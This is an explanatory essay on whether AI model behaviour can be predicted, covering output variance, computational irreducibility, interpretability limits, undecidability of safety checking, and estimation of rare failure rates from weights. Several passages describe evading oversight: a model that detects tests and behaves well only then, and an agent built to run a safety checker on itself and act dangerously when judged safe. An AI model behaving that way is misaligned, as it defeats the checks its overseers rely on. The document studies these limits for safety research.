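Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much answers vary when a model attempts the same task many times. They split the average error into two parts:

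error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, all of it variance. A forecaster who has seen a few answers can predict the first model's next mistake, but not the second's. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

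They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per task. The tasks included graduate-level science questions and SWE-bench, where a model acts as an agent to fix faults in real software. The share of the error that varied between attempts was higher on questions that took more reasoning and on software tasks that took more actions.

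Harder tasks also take longer, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same task. They split each question's attempts at the median amount of reasoning. The longer attempts had a much higher varying share, although their accuracy was about the same. Software tasks showed the same pattern for the number of actions.

This does not show that extra steps cause the variation. An attempt that takes an odd turn early may need more steps to recover, so the variation may cause the extra length. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, the varying share fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone does not explain the variation. They did not study the mechanism.

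A larger varying share also doesn't mean more mistakes. Bigger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, the varying share stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy.

Averaging o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced their variance in proportion to the number averaged, up to 32, and didn't change the bias. An agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average its actions this way, because each attempt would have to start from the same state of the world.

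This variation is not in itself evidence of chaos. Each attempt used a different seed, and attempts at the multiple-choice questions also used different worked examples in the prompt. Both were causes of divergence from the start. When asked for a random number, the base OLMo model gives widely varying answers after only a few tokens, simply because its probabilities are nearly even.

Variation that increases with length is not evidence of chaos either. Someone who tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to move one metre left or right will typically be 10 metres from the start after 100 steps and 100 metres after 10,000. But two walkers who start a centimetre apart and follow the same tosses stay a centimetre apart, so their Lyapunov exponent is zero. All the variation in where a walker ends up comes from the coin tosses.

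To test whether a model amplifies small differences, an experimenter has to keep the random draws the same and change something else, as Vera Zúñiga did with the rings. This is harder in ordinary text because each draw belongs to a position in the text. If one run uses an extra word, every later draw falls on a different word than in the other run, which brings back the sampling noise the experimenter meant to exclude.

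## Must a model be run to learn what it will do?

The simplest way to forecast what a stored model will do is to run a copy of it first. With the same weights, prompt, seed and arithmetic, the copy gives the same answer as the original, so the forecaster doesn't need a theory of how the model works.

Often, though, the forecaster doesn't have the input. Before release, nobody knows exactly what users will ask. If the model works as an agent, a perfect rehearsal would also need copies of the websites, programs and people it deals with.

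There may also be too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Running a sample of them lets us forecast how often a model will behave in a certain way, but the sample can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful on one prompt in ten million, a million test runs will miss it about 90% of the time.

Running a copy of a model sometimes predicts its behavior too late, because a copy that starts at the same time as the original and runs at the same speed also finishes at the same time. An operator can hold back a chat reply until someone has read it, but a self-driving car can't delay braking while a copy computes whether it will brake.

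A method that took much less work than running the model, or that covered many inputs at once, would help in all these cases. For some processes, there may be no such shortcut.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram named this property computational irreducibility. His book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) treats every system as a computation that takes some effort at each step. Science has mostly succeeded by finding the outcome with much less effort than the system itself uses, as when one formula gives an idealised planet's position after any length of time. If a process is irreducible, the only effective way to find its outcome is to trace every step.

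Wolfram's examples are cellular automata. In a simple one, each cell in a row is black or white, and all the cells update together according to a fixed rule. Under one such rule, a cell becomes black if at least one of its two neighbours was black, and white otherwise. A single black cell then grows into a chequerboard. The starting cell is black at every even step, so we know it will be black at step one million without tracing the steps.

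Under another rule, number 30 in Wolfram's list, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's old colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black, and the same colour as its left neighbour if both were white. If the pattern starts from a single black cell, that cell's successive colours are black, black, white, black, black, black, white, continuing without any obvious pattern. Tracing that cell to step one million takes roughly 500 billion updates of individual cells.

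Wolfram spent a long time looking for a direct way to calculate a cell's colour under rule 30, and his failure to find one suggested the idea of irreducibility. That failure is evidence that rule 30 is irreducible, but it doesn't prove it. Wolfram also found one class of systems that look complicated but have shortcuts, and he "strongly suspect[s]" that such systems are very rare. The claim that most complicated-looking processes are irreducible is therefore a conjecture.

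Irreducibility differs from chaos in what stands in the forecaster's way. Under rule 30, the forecaster knows the starting row exactly, so there is no error to grow, and the whole obstacle is the amount of work. The logistic map shows the reverse. It is chaotic, but if the starting population is written as sin²(θ), the population n years later is

sin²(2ⁿ × θ)

One formula thus replaces a thousand steps, but the sensitivity remains, so forecasting year 1,000 requires knowing θ to about 300 decimal places.

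Irreducibility by itself is a mild obstacle to forecasting a model's answer to one known prompt. The forecast takes about as much computation as running the model once, which is usually not much. Irreducibility matters much more if questions about all possible prompts also have no shortcut.

### Pockets of reducibility

You can still answer some questions about an irreducible process without running it. Under rule 30, colour spreads by at most one cell per step, so after 100 steps every cell more than 100 places from the starting cell must be white. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* calls such cases pockets of computational reducibility and says that every irreducible system has infinitely many of them.

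Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find these pockets. He trained a network with about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton's development, each 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a new pattern, the network usually continued the simple parts correctly. In the complicated parts it was often vaguely right but got the details wrong, and more training seemed unlikely to help much. This is the result to expect if the automaton is irreducible, though a larger network or a different method might have found a shortcut.

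Some language model outputs can also be predicted without running the model. Anyone who knows that the tuned gemma almost always answers 17 can forecast its reply, and once GPT-2 has entered a repetition loop at temperature zero, a reader can usually continue the text by hand.

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram expects such pockets to be limited in trained networks. In one experiment, each place in a grid could follow either of two simple rules, and he wanted an arrangement of rules that produced a pattern lasting exactly 50 steps. A program changed the rule at one random place at a time and kept any change that didn't make the result worse. Repeated runs found different arrangements that worked, and Wolfram could see no mechanism in most of them. A person can solve the same problem by putting the second rule in one well-chosen place, but the random search normally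 didn't find that solution. Wolfram concludes that training also picks out computations that happen to work, so we shouldn't expect a general explanation of what a trained network does.

This is a weak reason to doubt tidy explanations, because the grids are tiny and failing to see a mechanism in a picture doesn't show that there isn't one.

### Park's argument about interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its behaviour from its weights and internal activity. In 2022 Peter Park argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* that irreducibility restricts what they can achieve. Park was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. The argument has five premises:

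1. Large neural networks resemble living systems more than engineered ones, because training builds their structure much as evolution builds an animal's.
2. Living systems in their environments are often irreducible. Park quotes ecologists who give three causes: nobody can list the relevant features of a niche in advance, communities of species are complex, and they can create entirely new situations.
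3. The same causes will probably apply to an AGI acting in the world.
4. The most efficient way to predict an irreducible system is to run it in its exact environment, and data about its insides offer no shortcut.
5. The environment after release is usually unknown, so nobody can run the system in a copy of it.

Park concludes that studying networks in fine detail is unlikely to produce reliable safety predictions in the time available, and cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from its neurons up. Park would instead rely on simple models built from sound first principles. Biologists, for example, have a model that explains why most sexually reproducing species have equal numbers of male and female offspring. It is precise and applies very widely, but it covers only one trait. The equivalent for AI would be plans such as restricting the actions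 a system can take.

Several readers objected to the fourth premise. One of them, Erik, pointed out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. If researchers looked inside an unfamiliar chess network and found a search through possible moves that rated winning positions highly, they could guess before it played a game that it would play well. In a more general system, they might find a calculation that checks whether the system is being tested, and see what depends on the result. Erik called this unrealistically optimistic but thought nothing in Park's argument ruled it out. Park agreed that researchers might find such facts if they were lucky, but expected progress to be slow.

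Another reader, Beth, replied that the argument "proves much too much". If "irreducible" means that no simplified model gives useful predictions, then human beings aren't irreducible, because we can predict a good deal about them from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed completely, and said the main point had been how hard it is to identify intentions from a brain alone. A third, unnamed reader complained that "irreducible" turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property. Ecologists predict new situations badly and chemists rather well, and it is hard to tell in advance which science interpretability will resemble.

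The comparison with brains also drew criticism. Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, listed advantages that researchers have when studying a network but not a brain: they know the complete wiring, the learning rule and the training data, can read every internal value exactly, and can experiment on as many identical copies as they want. Park thought these advantages would speed up the work only moderately.

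The objectors are right that a system with no shortcut to its exact behaviour can still have shortcuts to useful facts about it. Wolfram's own account allows for these. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found some by replacing certain irreducible cellular automata with simpler ones that reproduce the large-scale pattern and leave out the small details.

But the facts we care about may not be among the easy ones. Park expects an intention to deceive to be spread through a network's fine details, much as sex drive is spread through an animal's genes. Biologists inferred from behaviour that evolution gave animals a drive to mate rather than a desire for descendants, since the two lead to different behaviour when birth control is available. They still know little about which genes produce the drive.

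Park's fifth premise holds up better, but it has little to do with irreducibility. Not knowing the environment is ordinary ignorance, and it would hamper a forecaster even if the network had a simple formula. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives a formal version. Suppose an AI learns that some feature of its world has changed, but not exactly how. Its earlier behaviour then gives no guarantee about what it will prefer in any situation, because in the worst case it could interpret the news in any way. Park also illustrates the point with a cellular automaton whose pattern changes drastically when one starting cell changes, but that is sensitivity to initial conditions, which is characteristic of chaos.

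Park's preferred method, running the system in a replica, also has a problem. Erik asked how testers could discover that a model is deceptive without giving it the chance to act on the deception. They would have to fool the model into taking the replica for the real world.

### Can a lesser mind predict a greater one?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a different reason why exact forecasts might fail, based on intelligence instead of complexity. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

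1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

An example from chess makes the reasoning plausible. In the 1990s, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who always knew Deep Blue's next move could play just as well by making that move.

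The weak point is the inference that anyone who can make the same decisions as a system must be as intelligent as it is. A beginner with an exact copy of the chess program on a laptop can predict its every move. If the laptop doesn't count as part of the beginner's intelligence, then a person can predict a superior player without matching its intelligence, and the inference fails. If it does count, the beginner is as good as the program, and the premise that no person can equal a superintelligence is false for people who own a copy of one.

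Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids the problem by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader objects in a comment there that someone could still work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search, so the principle also needs a time limit.

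With those limits, the argument shows that an unaided mind can't match all of a superior mind's decisions in the same amount of time, which is close to the definition of being superior. It doesn't apply to a predictor with a copy of that mind and a fast computer. Even an unaided mind may still predict many individual decisions. A weak chess player can often foresee that a strong program will take an undefended queen. In tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, no program can surprise them by playing better.

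Unpredictability is not a sign of intelligence either. The base OLMo model's choice of a number is almost impossible to forecast, yet making it takes no intelligence. The rule Yampolskiy suggests would therefore fail badly for OLMo, because it estimates a forecaster's surprise from the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the system.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can beat guessing, and that the makers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero could predict that their programs would try to win. Suppose a forecaster has an independent 50% chance of guessing each of an engine's moves correctly. The chance of guessing all 40 of its moves in a game is about one in a trillion, but the forecaster can still be almost certain who will win.

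*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how this is possible with the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport. The visitor doesn't know the city and can't predict any of the turns, but can confidently predict that they will reach the airport. The forecast would be the same if the friend lived in a different district and took different roads. The visitor has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan well enough to get there and knows the way.

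Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary player, RandomBlue, to show that such a forecast contains more than a forecast of the moves. On every turn you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. An odd move from Deep Blue also suggests that the move has an advantage you missed, whereas an odd move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

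With unlimited computing power the difference would disappear, because you could work out the best moves and so wouldn't assign the same probabilities. A real forecaster can't do that calculation, but can partly make up for it by knowing what a player is trying to do.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends this to AI in general. Using the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example, it argues that as an AI gets better at steering events, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

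The forecast that a very capable system will achieve its aims helps us predict what will happen only if we know those aims. Chess programmers know their program's goal because the rules of the game define it. Developers don't write a goal into a language model's weights, and training may instil something other than what they intended.

The path to an outcome can matter too. In chess, one win is as good as another, but the visitor who correctly forecasts an arrival at the airport hasn't forecast whether the friend will run a red light. Yampolskiy makes the same point about AI, arguing that there are endlessly many paths to any goal and that most of them have harmful side effects. A safety forecast therefore needs some information about the path, though it may not need every step. For example, it is useful to predict that the car will stay below the speed limit, even if nobody can predict each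 turn.

### Questions that no general method can answer

One way to get such information would be to analyse the program itself. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, explains how other researchers have applied this result to safety. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever harm anyone.

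*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs, for any given safety checker, an agent that the checker misjudges on every input. The agent first runs the checker on a description of itself. If the verdict is "unsafe", the agent makes only harmless requests, and if the verdict is "safe", it makes a dangerous one.

These proofs are sound, but they are about checkers that must handle all programs. A checker may still be right about a particular program, or give no verdict on the ones it can't handle. The contrary agent must also run the checker to the end, so it can't defeat one that needs more computing power than the agent has. And a network with a limited input length, run for a limited number of tokens, can receive only finitely many inputs. In principle a computer could try them all, although 10^500 prompts are too many to try in practice.

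The same split between the general problem and particular cases appears in neuroscience. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) propose that anyone who claims to understand a circuit must be able to find the smallest set of changes that would give it a desired new behaviour, without trying every possibility. Under certain assumptions, no general method can do this, but they describe some standard systems for which it is possible.

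### How hard is it to find a circuit?

For finite networks, the practical question is how fast the work of analysing them grows with their size. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied the search for circuits, small groups of neurons responsible for a behaviour, in multi-layer perceptrons. These are simple layered networks that also form part of every transformer.

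Many of the questions are NP-hard. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Trying every group of neurons is impractical, since even 100 neurons can form about 10^30 groups. In the table, "hard" means NP-hard or the equivalent for yes-or-no questions where "no" is the answer that is easy to check.

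| Question about a network | For known inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can a group of limited size give the same output on its own? | hard | believed harder still |
| Is there a small group whose removal changes the output? | hard | at least as hard |
| Is there a small group whose values, copied from one run into others, give those runs the first one's output? | hard | at least as hard |
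| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a chosen set? | hard, but fast if the set is small | at least as hard |
| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs but not to another? | fast | unknown |
| Which group is enough on its own and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it? | fast | unknown |

The difficulty remains when the network is shallower. For the first three questions, even approximating the smallest group is hard, under all five kinds of approximation that Adolfi and colleagues considered.

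The last question in the table is much easier because it doesn't ask for the smallest group. A researcher can switch off neurons one by one until the output changes. The neurons still on just before the change are enough to produce the original output, and the last one switched off is essential to that group. For 10,000 neurons, this takes at most 10,000 forward passes. A popular automated method also removes components one at a time, and Adolfi and colleagues think this explains its mixed results. The method finds groups that work on the tested inputs, but they may include unnecessary neurons or fail on other inputs.

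When the input is known, a single forward pass gives the output, so the hard part is finding the neurons responsible for it. The right-hand column matters for inputs that nobody has run, where a forecast from the weights would be most valuable. Researchers can also translate the known-input versions of the first three questions into problems for SAT solvers, programs that often solve large practical cases of NP-complete problems quickly. No efficient translation of that kind is expected for the first question over all inputs.

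### Worst cases and trained networks

"Hard" in the table describes the worst case, meaning that no fast method works on every network. The difficult networks might be unusual ones that training never produces.

A worst-case result can mean little in practice, as the training of neural networks shows. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) recounts Blum and Rivest's 1992 proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights would make a certain small network classify a list of examples correctly. The network has two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each either on or off. Developers still train networks with billions of weights every day, because they don't need to solve every possible case or fit every example perfectly.

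Results about average cases are harder to dismiss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses two-layer networks that answer "yes" only if the input passes several threshold tests. Under an assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can learn to predict every such network from examples of its answers, even if the method can use any kind of predictor. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) explains that cryptographic assumptions also imply the stronger result that problems can be drawn at random in such a way that a typical one is hard. Under these assumptions, there are families of functions that an observer without the weights has no realistic chance of predicting from past outputs.

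Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a member of such a family by learning from examples, because gradient descent is itself an efficient method and can't learn a function from examples if no efficient method can. But a forecaster may have far fewer examples than the developer had. The argument also doesn't cover what a network does on inputs unlike its training data, or a network whose weights someone set deliberately.

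Trained networks might also have some regular structure that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this but think the evidence so far is against it. *Certified Circuits* (2026) supplies some of that evidence. It reports that one common method finds markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrase the prompts. It also describes work that proves a particular circuit is faithful to its network under small changes to the input, a much narrower task than finding the best circuit for all inputs.

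Training can even make a network's weights harder to recover. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) examined how hard it is to work out the weights of 20-layer networks, trained on small pictures of digits and clothes, from their answers alone. Some neurons were almost always on or almost always off. The chance of seeing one switch fell exponentially with the depth of the network, so the number of queries needed to recover the weights rose exponentially. On most inputs, a forecaster can safely ignore the possibility that such a neuron will switch. But if a rare input does switch it, the network may respond in a way that was almost impossible to foresee from its earlier answers.

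## Can average behaviour be calculated from the weights?

An average can be much easier to forecast than a single result. For the logistic map, the short formula (2/π) × arcsin(√a) gives the share of years that a typical population spends below any level a.

The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, is looking for similar shortcuts in neural networks. Its researchers want to calculate a network's average output from the weights, without running the network on sample inputs. They call the result a mechanistic estimate.

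A failure rate is also an average. Suppose a second program checks each of a model's answers and outputs 1 if the answer is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. Its average output is the probability of a catastrophic answer. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how analysing the two programs could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate this probability. Suppose the analysis shows that the checker outputs 1 exactly when three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds one time in a million. The probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, whereas estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10¹⁸.

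### A single unit

Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If the input follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average output is

s / √(2π) ≈ 0.399s

Sampling can estimate the same number by averaging the outputs for random inputs. The variance of the output is s²/2 − s²/(2π), or about 0.341s², so N draws give a standard error of s × √(0.341/N). Reducing that to 0.001s takes about 340,000 draws, whereas the formula gives the exact value with one multiplication.

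A similar formula works when the input has a mean m other than zero:

average output = m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

The second layer is harder because its inputs are no longer normal. For example, suppose a third ReLU receives the output of one ReLU minus that of another, where the first two have independent inputs and s = 1. This difference has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. If it were normal, the third unit's average output would be 0.399 × 0.826 = 0.329. The true value is 0.282. The estimate is too high because the difference, unlike a normal variable, is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both of the first two units are off.

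### Cumulant propagation

Statisticians describe a distribution's shape with a series of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. In the three-unit example, the difference has a fourth cumulant of 0.559. The first correction based on this cumulant lowers the estimate from 0.329 to 0.313, which removes about a third of the error.

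The centre introduced a method called cumulant propagation in 2022, which carries such numbers through a whole network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, developed it for multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) in which every layer has the same number of neurons, n. It works like this:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. These are independent normal numbers, so each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
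2. Carry the cumulants through the layer's weights W. This step is exact. The new means are W times the old means, and the new table of covariances is W × (old table) × Wᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Third-order cumulants need three copies of W, and so on.
3. Carry them through the ReLUs. The one-unit formulas give each neuron's new mean and variance. The new covariance of two neurons is roughly the old one times the probability that the first neuron is on times the probability that the second is on. If the method tracks higher cumulants, they add corrections.
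4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every hidden layer, apply the last weights, and read off the means of the outputs.

For example, if two neurons have variance 1 and covariance 0.1 before the ReLUs, and each is on half the time, step 3 gives a new covariance of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The exact value is 0.0258.

Errors like this one enter only in step 3, and they shrink as the network gets wider. A neuron in a wide random network adds up hundreds of small contributions, so its total is nearly normal, and two neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. This scaling depends on calculating each neuron's variance separately, because variances don't shrink with width. When Wu and colleagues removed that calculation and a related correction, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

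The method uses the weights of one particular random network, whereas the theory of order and chaos in random networks describes average behaviour over all possible weights.

### Beating sampling in random networks

Estimating an average output to within an error e by sampling takes about 1/e² forward passes. In a network of width n, each pass takes about n² multiplications per layer, so the total per layer is on the order of n²/e². When e is no larger than about 1/n, Wu and colleagues' best version needs only on the order of n/e² multiplications per layer, n times fewer. At e = 1/n, for example, tracking means and covariances is enough. That takes about n³ multiplications per layer, or 17 million at width 256, while sampling takes n² passes, or about 4.3 billion multiplications per layer.

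These figures leave out constant factors, so Wu and colleagues also measured the advantage directly. They used ReLU networks of width 256 and found the true averages by running about 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, sampling needed around 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the best versions of their method to reach the same accuracy. With four layers, the factor was mostly between 10 and 100, but over 100 in some tests. With eight layers, the method fell behind sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Spreading the sample inputs more evenly, a standard improvement on random sampling, improved sampling by a factor of at most about ten.

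Depth is a problem because each layer adds to the errors of the one before. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers the mean squared error is at most of order (L/n)ᴷ, so at fourth order (K = 4), doubling the depth could multiply the error by 16. Sampling error does not grow with depth. The comparisons are also based on arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the new method often took longer to run than sampling because nobody had optimised the program for the hardware.

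The method did best on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLUs with switches that output 1 when their input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became a probability. They limited the method to about as much arithmetic as 5,695 sample runs. For events with a probability of about two in a million, its typical error was under 30%. Sampling has a 99% chance of missing such an event in 5,695 runs, and a single hit would give an estimate 100 times too high. The method remained more accurate than sampling down to probabilities of nearly two in a hundred million.

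Developers could in principle train a model to lower such an estimate, so that it avoids a failure that never occurred during training. Wu and colleagues tried a simpler version, using calculated averages instead of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

### From random to trained networks

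All these results are for random weights and normally distributed inputs. The proofs also assume that the depth is fixed while the width grows, and that the activation function is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the method worked in experiments with ReLU and two other common activation functions. Even for random networks, nobody knows whether a method of this kind can match sampling when the network is very deep or very narrow.

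The restriction to random weights is the most serious one, because training produces the kind of structure that the method leaves out. Suppose training creates a neuron that switches on only when ten particular others are on together. Low-order cumulants can miss this dependence. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ groups of ten, far too many to track, so the estimator would need a way to identify the group that matters.

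The Alignment Research Center calls this kind of information "advice". Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which one proves a first case and then shows that each case implies the next. Random networks are the first case, because training starts from a random network. The next step would be a procedure that updates the advice every time training updates the weights. The centre expects this to be much harder, and the paper does not attempt it.

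### The matching sampling principle

The centre's researchers believe that suitable advice always exists. They call this conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network architecture has an estimator, and that every setting of the weights has a piece of advice, at most about as long as the weights themselves, with which the estimator meets three conditions:

- It takes no more time than about 1/e² forward passes.
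- Its squared error is at most e² times the variance of the network's output, which is what sampling achieves on average with 1/e² passes.
- It is mechanistic.

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs. The circuit outputs 1 49% of the time, though a simple analysis suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only the first ten inputs affect the output, and the advice includes this fact, the estimator can try all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact answer.

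This version of the principle has a loophole, because the advice could contain the answer. The centre's official version therefore requires the estimator to do as well as sampling, on average, over randomly chosen questions about the network. There are too many possible questions for the advice to list all the answers.

Nobody has defined "mechanistic" exactly. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, gives a working rule that a mechanistic estimator should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose an analysis predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing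 in the analysis connects those 100 inputs with the rest. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate will be far too low until a better analysis explains why. The rule makes more sense for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, since good behaviour on 100 test inputs would then be little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The basic principle is only that the advice exists, but a forecaster also needs to be able to find it. The centre has a stronger version in which a second program monitors the training and builds up the advice, taking about as long as the training itself. This would roughly double the cost of making a model. Monitoring the training might be unavoidable, because most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that studying its code would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs.

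The evidence for the principle comes mainly from random problems. For example, the centre's methods match sampling when estimating how often a random point satisfies a long list of random conditions. By the end of 2025, its researchers had also made partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the last layer of weights was trained.

Real inputs are a further difficulty, since no formula describes the questions people send to a chatbot. The June account proposes learning the distribution of inputs from examples and then calculating how the network responds to it. If the inputs were normal with a known spread and an unknown mean, for example, one would estimate the mean from the examples and calculate the rest with a formula. Sampling is acceptable here because nothing has optimised the world's data to mislead the observer, whereas training optimises a model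 to look good to its developers. The centre has done very little concrete work on this part.

### AlgZoo

Even tiny trained networks can be hard to analyse. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that the centre more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

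A network with 10 weights does the task for lists of two numbers, where it only has to pick the smaller. It calculates a score for each position. The difference between the scores is a weighted difference of the two numbers, with coefficients that depend on which region of the plane the pair falls in. In four of the six regions, the coefficients guarantee a correct answer. In the other two, they are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the border between the network's two answers is slightly tilted from the correct border. The wedge between the two borders covers a fraction 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, which gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to find it.

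Checking every region becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. For the 32-weight network, which handles lists of three, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling.

The next network they studied closely has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, and is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten numbers. As it reads the list, one neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others calculate the maximum with one recent number left out, which is useful because removing the largest number from a list makes the second-largest the new maximum. The researchers could describe only five neurons in this way, and most of the other eleven have many more connections. They used the same idea to build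 a network of 22 hidden neurons by hand that is 99% accurate, but they still don't know how the trained network does the task.

The centre would consider it a major research breakthrough if estimates from the weights matched sampling on this network, partly because sampling takes so little computation here. A single run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take 29 million, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Those runs measure the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Estimates from the weights would have to be as accurate for the same amount of arithmetic, on average over many similar networks, because a single estimate could be right by luck.

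### Rare outputs in small language models

The centre had already tested estimates on trained language models in 2024, with methods that do run sample inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu (not the Wilson Wu of the 2026 paper) and Hilton (2024) fed random strings of tokens to transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight styles of string, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a given token would get the highest score. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs per style to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens whose probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to get the highest score even once in ordinary sampling.

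One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that trigger the rare token. It draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes triggers more common than they are under the original distribution p, and then corrects for the change:

probability = average over inputs x drawn from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if x triggers the token, otherwise 0 ]

If q makes a certain trigger 10,000 times as common, each hit counts as one ten-thousandth of a hit. Wu and Hilton used gradients to help choose q, finding which input tokens would raise the target token's score. One version adjusted each position in the text separately, and another changed one token at a time while taking the rest of the text into account.

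The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs ordinary inputs, without needing to find a trigger, and records the model's internal state just before the final scores. It then splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial states, some of which may produce the rare token even if no actual run did.

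Searching for triggers gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Adjusting each position separately worked better on the smaller models, while the version that considered the whole text worked better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. This seems sensible, because underestimating a danger is usually the worse mistake.

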